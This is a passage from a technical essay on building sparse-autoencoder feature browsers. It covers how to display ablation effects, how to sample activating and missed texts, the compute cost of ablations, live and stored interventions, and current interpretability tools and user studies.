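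A legend in complete sentences explains the colours best, such as "blue line: removing the feature makes this token less likely". "Positive effect" is too vague, and "important token" doesn't give the direction of the change. The legend should be visible without hovering, because conventions differ between tools. In SAEfarer, a coloured line under a token means the feature is active on it, but in the 2023 interface it means ablation changed the prediction. In one of ConceptViz's charts, blue means high activation and red means low activation.

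The underline colours also need a shared scale. If the page rescales them for each text, a change of 0.01 in one example can look as strong as a change of 1 in the next. Effects in log-likelihood have the same meaning for every feature, so the whole browser can use one scale, for instance with full colour at 1 and the exact number available for larger effects. But the units of activations depend on how the SAE scales its decoder directions, so it makes sense to colour activations relative to the feature's own maximum and print that maximum on the page.

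Line style, as well as colour, should show the sign of the effect. A solid line for "less likely" and a dashed line for "more likely" remain clear in a black-and-white printout and to readers who can't distinguish the colours. Thickness can show the size of the effect. If the page hides very small effects, the legend should give the cutoff, since otherwise a token with no line looks as if its prediction didn't change at all.

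The data behind the page should also make signs explicit. The code for *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* requires the sign as an input to its steering function, a change made after a wrong assumption about direction produced a steering effect of exactly 0.0. A column named "log-likelihood after minus before" is safer than one named "effect" because it shows which way the difference was taken.

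### Which activating texts to show

Pages often start with the texts on which a feature is most active, because these make its meaning easiest to see. Templeton and colleagues (2024) took their examples from each feature's top 20 texts and linked to a larger random sample. A reader who doesn't follow the link sees only the strongest activations, which also fit the label best.

Showing only the top examples can hide serious faults. According to Bricken and colleagues, many neurons that respond to unrelated things seem to have one meaning when viewed this way. To avoid this in their own evaluation, they divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One of the researchers then scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, rating each interval separately without knowing whether it came from a feature or a neuron.

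The scale ran up to 14 and took into account how well the examples and promoted tokens fitted the proposed meaning. The median score was 12 for intervals from features and 0 for intervals from neurons. Features therefore scored well even with weak activations included, although their stronger intervals fitted the descriptions better than their weaker ones. A feature page can show this by giving a few texts from each interval.

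The page should give the share of active tokens in each activation interval, because sampling by interval does not show which activations are typical. For example, if a feature's maximum activation is 11 but its activation is below 1 on 95% of active tokens, ten of the 11 equal intervals together contain only 5% of active tokens. A separate random sample of active tokens shows what the feature usually responds to.

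Rare features may not have enough examples for all of this. The page for the Gemma 2 feature about dashboards, mentioned above, uses 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each and lists an activation density of 0.003%. If density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, there are only about 94 active tokens, or fewer than nine per interval on average. The plotly feature's page uses 238,145 texts of 512 tokens each and lists a density of 0.008%. On the same assumption, it has nearly 10,000 active tokens, which is more than enough. A page should show the number of active tokens as well as the percentage, and leave an interval visibly empty if it has no examples.

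The measured effect also depends on which texts are used. If a feature has smaller effects where it is less active, as the Arabic-script feature does, an average over the top 20 texts will overstate its effect on a typical text. The main number on the page should be an average over a random sample of contexts where the feature is active, and a breakdown by activation strength can show how the effect grows. Sorting examples by effect helps find interesting cases, but the average should not come from those examples.

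Each example should open to its full text. Kerrigan and colleagues report that this was a common request in a pilot study of SAEfarer with five doctoral students. The snippets sometimes had too little context to show what a feature responded to. When someone copied a snippet into the test field, the activations might not match those on the page, because the snippet lacked earlier words that had influenced them. Most of the students also wanted to see every feature active on a given text, which the second view of the 2023 interface shows for its 25 texts.

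### Texts where the feature should be active but isn't

Even a perfect sample of activating texts cannot show where a feature fails to activate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures without relying on a written description of the feature. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activated a feature and asked it for ten similar texts. The share of the new texts that activated the feature is its sensitivity.

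In an SAE with about a million features on Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the tested features had descriptions that scored at least 0.9 for predicting activations. Of these, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the texts that should have activated them. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

Poorly written test texts probably don't explain these failures. Human judges compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with snippets that did activate it. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the snippets and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of real activating texts as indistinguishable. But the 6% may not apply to all features. Tian and colleagues had to drop almost 80% of the 10,000 features they sampled, because the features were too rare or often failed to activate even on shortened versions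 of their own examples. The failures on shortened examples are another reason for a page to show full texts.

A feature's page should have a separate group of texts that contain the concept but don't activate the feature. For a concept with an exact definition, such as Arabic script, a program can find these texts by searching ordinary text. For vaguer concepts, a language model can write new examples, as in the study of sensitivity. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses paraphrases and counts a feature as dropping out if it is active on the original text but not on the paraphrase. For TopK SAEs, the paper treats a large share of activations very close to the cutoff as a warning sign, since a small change in wording could push them below it.

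ConceptViz finds mismatches between a feature's description and its activations by plotting texts in a matrix. One axis ranks texts by how strongly they activate the feature, and the other by how similar they are to the description, measured with language model embeddings. Texts with high similarity and low activation may be cases the feature misses. Texts with low similarity and high activation may show that the description is wrong or incomplete. In one example, a feature described as being about plants activated strongly on a text in which "plant" meant a factory, so the feature apparently responds to the word as well as to the botanical meaning.

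A person should check the candidates that the similarity filter selects, because a text can resemble a description without containing the concept. Readers can also test their own ideas. A user of ConceptViz found a feature for heroic films that was active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. From the activating texts alone, the user could easily have mistaken it for a general hero feature.

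For each missed text, the page should list the other features that are active on the relevant words, as the second view does for "al-". It should not report an ablation effect of zero as a finding.

### A mock page

The page below combines these recommendations for an imaginary feature. All of its numbers are invented.

```
FEATURE 1207                                    ALL NUMBERS INVENTED
SAE          layer 12, 16,384 features
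Description  a number that gives a temperature

EFFECT OF REMOVING THE FEATURE
Result       loss on the next token rises by 0.21
             (95% interval 0.16 to 0.26)
Controls     20 matched features: changes from -0.01 to +0.04
Contexts     240 held-out texts, one random active token in each
Baseline     original model, reconstruction error kept in both runs
Edit         activation set to zero on every token

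ACTIVATION   CONTEXTS   AVERAGE RISE IN LOSS
0 to 2       168        0.05
2 to 4        48        0.40
4 to 6        24        0.95

```
EXAMPLE (activation 4.6; open for full text)
Heat the oven to [180] degrees and grease the tin.
                       =======
                       -0.69
[ ]   the feature is active on this token
===   removing the feature makes this token less likely
~~~   removing the feature makes this token more likely
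Numbers under the lines are changes in log-likelihood.
```

CONCEPT PRESENT, FEATURE INACTIVE: 3 of 10 new texts
It was minus forty outside when the engine died.

OTHER TESTS
Later tokens   no effect above 0.01   0.002 (-0.003 to 0.007), 240 texts
German texts   unclear                0.04 (-0.05 to 0.13), 12 texts
Python code    not tested             feature inactive in all 5,000 files
Another SAE    not tested             no comparison run
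```

The range for the controls matters more than their average. If one of the 20 matched features had raised the loss by 0.25, an effect of 0.21 would be much less impressive, even if the controls averaged close to zero. The choice of contexts belongs next to the result because, as the breakdown by activation shows, the 24 contexts with the strongest activation would alone have given an effect of 0.95, more than four times the average for all 240.

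The last part of the page separates three results that a feature browser could easily merge. For later tokens, the whole interval lies within the preset limit of 0.01. For German texts, the interval extends to 0.13, so 12 texts are too few to decide. For Python code, there is nothing to measure because the feature was never active in the files.

Features that nobody has tested need a "not tested" label and an empty value in the data. If the browser stores missing results as zero, sorting by effect will mix these features with those that the model appears not to need. Example texts need a similar label, because a text without underlines could mean that ablation changed none of the model's predictions on it or that nobody ran the ablation. If nobody ran it, the page should label the text "effects not computed".

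## How to compute the effects for a browser and let readers run their own

Showing an ablation effect under every token of a feature's example texts takes one model run for each feature on each text. A typical SAE needs several hundred thousand short runs, which one GPU can finish in under an hour if the model is small. Readers may also want to test their own texts, which the site has to run through the model while they wait.

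### From texts to stored effects

The pipeline starts by running a large sample of texts through the model up to the SAE's layer and recording which features are active on each token. Li and colleagues use a Neuronpedia sample of 36,864 texts with 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. Saving all 16,384 activations for every token as 16-bit numbers would take about 155 GB. If 100 features are active on an average token, saving only their activations, each with a 16-bit feature number, takes about 1.9 GB.

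For a very large model, even this first pass takes serious engineering. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company added activation recording to a fast inference server. With that server, Goodfire could apply its methods to the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking in one overnight run.

The program then chooses example texts for each feature. It can draw a random sample of 20 without listing every text on which the feature is active. It keeps the first 20 such texts. After that, it adds the n-th to the sample with probability 20/n, replacing one of the current 20 at random. This gives every such text the same chance of selection. If a page shows examples from several activation intervals, the program needs a separate sample for each interval.

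Rare features won't fill their quota, because a feature that is active on one token in a million will appear only about five times in 4.7 million tokens. On Neuronpedia, one feature of Llama-3.1-8B is labeled "references to web browsing and navigation" but has no known activations in a sample of 24,576 texts. The pipeline can't measure an effect for it until someone finds a text that activates it.

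Running the ablations text by text takes less compute than running them feature by feature, because several features usually share a text. If 16,384 features each need 20 examples from 36,864 texts, an average text serves about nine features. The program runs the text once up to the SAE's layer, keeps the vectors in memory, ablates the nine features and moves on to the next text. With 2,304 entries per vector, the vectors for one text take up about 0.6 MB. Saving a separate copy for every pair of feature and text would take 193 GB.

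```
for each text:
    x = run_up_to_sae_layer(text)
    f = encode(x)
    for each batch of features that use this text:
        copies = [x]                       # unablated copy first
        for each feature i in the batch:
            x_edited = x with f[t][i] * d[i] subtracted on every token t
            add x_edited to copies
        scores = log_likelihoods(run_remaining_layers(copies))
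        for each feature i in the batch:
            save its activations and (its scores - scores[0])
```

Each batch includes an unablated copy so that the ablated and unablated runs round in the same way. The program should also subtract the two log-likelihoods before it converts the result to 16 bits. Near −5, bfloat16 can only store log-likelihoods in steps of about 0.03, so an effect of 0.01 would either vanish or appear three times too large. The difference is small enough for 16 bits to store accurately.

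The program should save its settings with the results so that readers can repeat the calculations. These settings include the exact versions of the model, tokeniser, SAE and software; the dataset and the ID numbers of the texts; the baseline; the tokens edited; the replacement value; and the number format. The page for the web-browsing feature gives the number, length and source of its texts, followed by "No Configuration Found", so readers can find similar texts but can't repeat a calculation.

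The record should also include units. The example code for *SAEDashboard* rescales an SAE's decoder directions to length 1 before it generates a page, so anyone who multiplies activations from that page by the directions in the original SAE file will subtract the wrong amount.

### The budget

Ablating each of 16,384 features on its own twenty texts takes 327,680 runs over a total of 41.9 million tokens. The unablated copies add roughly 11% to that if each text needs only one batch.

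If the SAE is halfway up the model, each ablated run needs only half the layers, but the output step, which computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, still runs in full. Suppose a model has 2.0 billion weights in its layers and 0.6 billion in its output step, and each weight requires two arithmetic operations per token. At 100 trillion useful operations per second, the ablated runs take 36 minutes starting from the first layer and 22 minutes starting from the middle, a saving of 38%.

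The program can save more time by skipping the tokens before the first one where the feature is active, since the ablation can't affect them. It only has to keep their attention keys and values from the unablated run, because later tokens attend to them.

Storing the activation and the effect as 16-bit values for each token takes about 168 MB for the whole SAE, or 10 KB per feature. Storing the change in every logit would take 4.2 TB with GPT-2's vocabulary, so a page that lists the tokens most affected by an ablation should store only a short list for each feature.

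Twenty texts are enough to draw underlines, but estimating an average effect with a useful interval requires more, and so do the matched controls. The table uses the same assumptions with 240 texts per feature, as on the mock page, and places the SAE halfway through the model's layers.

| Plan for each of 16,384 features | Ablated runs | Tokens | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 texts, no controls | 0.33 million | 42 million | 22 minutes |
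| 240 texts, no controls | 3.9 million | 503 million | 4.5 hours |
| 240 texts, one control on each | 7.9 million | 1.0 billion | 9 hours |
| 240 texts, 20 controls on each | 83 million | 10.6 billion | 3.9 days |

In the third plan, the researcher can still use 20 controls by cycling through them, one per text. This gives a good estimate of the controls' average effect, but each control gets only 12 texts, so the range from the weakest effect to the strongest is less reliable. A sensible compromise is to run the first plan for the whole SAE and the last plan for features that someone intends to cite.

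### When to screen with gradient estimates

The basic plan takes 22 minutes, which is short enough to run in full. Screening becomes necessary when every active feature on every token is a candidate for ablation, as in a search for the texts where a feature matters most. With 100 active features per token, the 36,864 texts contain about 472 million feature-token pairs. Ablating each pair separately would take 1,440 times as many runs as the basic plan, but one backward pass per text estimates the effects of all of them.

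Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows how to combine true ablation with a score that takes little compute, though it studies connections between a model's parts instead of SAE features. The researchers rewrote a one-layer model as about 331 million connections and used 537 million tokens to estimate how much each one changes the output distribution. They measured how removing a connection affects the loss only for selected groups and a random sample. The score was good at finding connections that matter, but some high-scoring ones made the predictions worse. The score couldn't distinguish these from helpful connections because it measures only the size of an effect.

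The random sample is worth copying because it shows what the screening missed. Suppose a researcher ranks 1,000 features by a gradient estimate, then ablates the top 100 and a random 50 of the other 900. If two of the 50 have large effects, the screening probably missed about 36 features with large effects. This check is especially useful for the Gemma 2 models, where Guo and colleagues found that gradient estimates tracked the size of the true effects less closely. The browser should label a feature's effect as an estimate until someone runs the ablation.

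### Stored effects or live ones

A stored page loads almost immediately and needs no GPU, while a live ablation needs a model already in memory. On the assumptions above, the calculation for a 128-token text takes about 4 milliseconds, so most of the delay comes from the network, the queue and the software. Generating new text is slower because the model has to run again for every token.

Neuronpedia's live activations and steering now run on software called interp-engine, which Lin (2026) describes in *Introducing*. In a demonstration on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a different interpretability method, interp-engine generated text about seven times as fast as the widely used Transformers library. Lin, who created Neuronpedia, writes that the extra speed lets the site host larger models and accept more requests.

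The GPU time needed for stored effects depends on the number of features, while for live effects it depends mainly on how long a GPU has to stay available. Readers may never open many of the pages in a large browser, so a site can compute a feature's effects when someone first opens its page and store them for later visitors. If readers open 1,000 of the 16,384 pages, this takes 20,000 runs instead of 327,680. But nobody can sort the whole SAE by effect, because most of the values are missing.

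Readers can run live ablation on any text, including cases the researcher didn't think of. A reader who suspects that the temperature feature also responds to drug doses can check by typing a sentence about a dose. But readers tend to keep trying prompts until something interesting happens, so an effect found this way needs testing on new texts.

Stored effects are also easier to reproduce because every reader sees the same numbers, but a live result can change when the site updates its model or software. While checking interp-engine on more than 50 models, Lin found several incorrect outputs in other engines, so the model's name isn't enough to identify a result. A permanent link containing the prompt, edit, settings and numbers helps identify each live result. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library for tracing how features affect one another. The library's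 interface already puts a reader's whole annotated circuit into the web address.

Weightpedia is a browser built on stored ablation effects, although its pages are for single weights in a small model of Python code. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) quotes its creators' description of the method. The creators set one weight to zero, measure the KL divergence on many samples of code, and show examples from different bands of effect size. They aim to write a short program that predicts when each weight matters. The same standard would suit SAE features with exact definitions, such as the one for Arabic script.

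### Ablating features on a reader's own text

Hundreds of features may be active on a short prompt, so readers need a ranked list like the one in sae_vis. Neuronpedia can run a reader's text through a model and search for the features that match it best. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets readers select patches of an image and shows the features with the highest summed activations over those patches.

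A feature's activation was a poor guide to its ablation effect in Claude 3 Sonnet. To rank features by effect instead, the reader has to choose what to explain, such as why the model prefers "degrees" to "minutes" after "Heat the oven to 180". The site can then run the model once, use one backward pass to estimate every feature's effect on the difference between the two logits, and ablate the top 50 features in a single batch. The reader gets 50 measured effects after a short wait.

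Readers should be able to remove several features together and compare the joint effect with the effect of removing each one alone, since features can substitute for one another. The site can also ablate a matched control in the same batch.

The clearest comparison shows the model's predictions for the same text side by side, with and without the feature. Comparing two generated texts is harder. Once they differ by a word, the model continues from different contexts, and many of the later differences come from that word. If the model samples its words, two texts can differ even without an edit, so the site should generate several texts for each setting and include unedited ones from different random seeds.

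### What current tools let a user do

McDougall no longer actively maintains sae_vis, whose last published version is 0.3.6, and suggests SAELens as an alternative. *SAEDashboard* had reached version 0.7.3 by April 2026 and can process features and tokens in batches. Anyone who wants effects to appear on hover can use sae_vis or add the calculation to *SAEDashboard*.

SAELens, now at version 6, suits people who can write Python. The user writes a short function that sets a feature's activation to zero, and the library applies it during the run. The guide also shows how to zero the reconstruction error separately, which helps show how much of a behaviour depends on what the SAE failed to capture. Gemma 3 models need a different part of the library, which the guide describes as beta.

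The library circuit-tracer works with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input instead of rebuilding the same vector. Ablating a transcoder feature removes part of what the neurons add to the residual stream, so the effect isn't interchangeable with that of ablating an SAE feature with the same label. The user gives a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new activation. An activation of zero ablates the feature at that position. The library returns the new logits and transcoder feature activations, so the user can also see which later features changed.

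Hanna and colleagues demonstrated this with Gemma-2-2B and a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and those of a group of California features by 10. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.30. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state before naming its capital, but little evidence of what ablating the Texas features would do, because multiplying an activation by −4 changes it five times as much as setting it to zero, and the experiment also raised the California features.

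In a second demonstration, the model switched from Spanish to English when its Spanish features were changed. The caption says the features were ablated, but the text says they were set to −2 times their original activations, which changes them three times as much as ablation would. A live tool should show the old and new activations next to the result so that readers can tell these edits apart.

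Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for circuit tracing with Gemma-2-2B, and up to 40 GB for larger models. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that version 0.3.1 can work with any model in the Transformers library if the user supplies a simple mapping of its parts. The user still needs transcoders for that model.

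People who don't write code can run circuit-tracer's interventions on Neuronpedia. The site's separate steering tool has settings for strength, temperature (how random the model's word choice is) and random seed. Neuronpedia also offers exports and a programming interface, and it holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data. A researcher could take example texts from the site and compute the missing ablation effects locally. The site's code has been open source since March 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*).

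In ConceptViz, readers enter a prompt and generate texts at several steering strengths at once. One of its two worked examples uses a feature for plants and a prompt about a beautiful garden. Raising the feature made the text mention more plants, and suppressing it shifted the text towards the surroundings and feelings. The tool adds a chosen multiple of the decoder direction to the model's activations, which generally can't reproduce an ablation. Suppose a feature's activations on three tokens are 4, 0 and 2. Ablation subtracts 4, 0 and 2, so all three become zero. Steering every token with a strength of −4 brings the first to zero but leaves the others at −4 and −2.

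The vision tool by Stevens and colleagues keeps the reconstruction error in both runs. In one example, a reader selects a blue jay's wing, finds a feature for blue feathers and reduces it. The classifier then predicts Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue feathers.

Another example uses a model that labels each part of an image. Suppressing a sand feature everywhere changed the labels of the sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water", and left the other areas largely unchanged. These live edits take little compute because only the model's final layer and a small classifier run after the SAE. Both results fit the features' descriptions well, but they come from hand-picked images and have no matched controls, so they don't show how often such edits work.

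### Whether seeing effects improves readers' judgments

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students, three of whom had experience in explainability research. Each 80-minute session had four equal parts. The students learned the system, looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", explored a concept of their own choice, and then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview.

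On a scale of 1 to 5, the students gave the steering view an average of 4.58 for showing a feature's causal impact on the output, and eight of the 12 gave it the top score. The view for testing a feature's activation on new text averaged 4.42, and ease of learning averaged 4.33, the lowest of the ten questions. One student said that users sometimes needed several attempts at steering to discover anything meaningful. If readers try many prompts and steering strengths but remember only the striking results, they will overestimate what the feature does. The tool could reduce this risk by keeping every attempt visible.

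The ratings show that the students liked the system and found it usable, but not that it improved their judgments, because the study had no comparison group and didn't report how often participants judged a feature correctly, only their ratings and comments. The study also used steering, so it doesn't test ablation displays. The pilot study of SAEfarer doesn't test them either, since that browser shows no ablation effects.

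A direct test would give one group of readers pages with activations only and another group the same pages with ablation effects added. Both groups would judge the same labels, some deliberately wrong, and predict which tokens an ablation would affect in new texts. A third group could see effects taken from other features. If these readers became just as confident as those who saw the real effects, showing effects would be making the labels more persuasive without improving the readers' accuracy.
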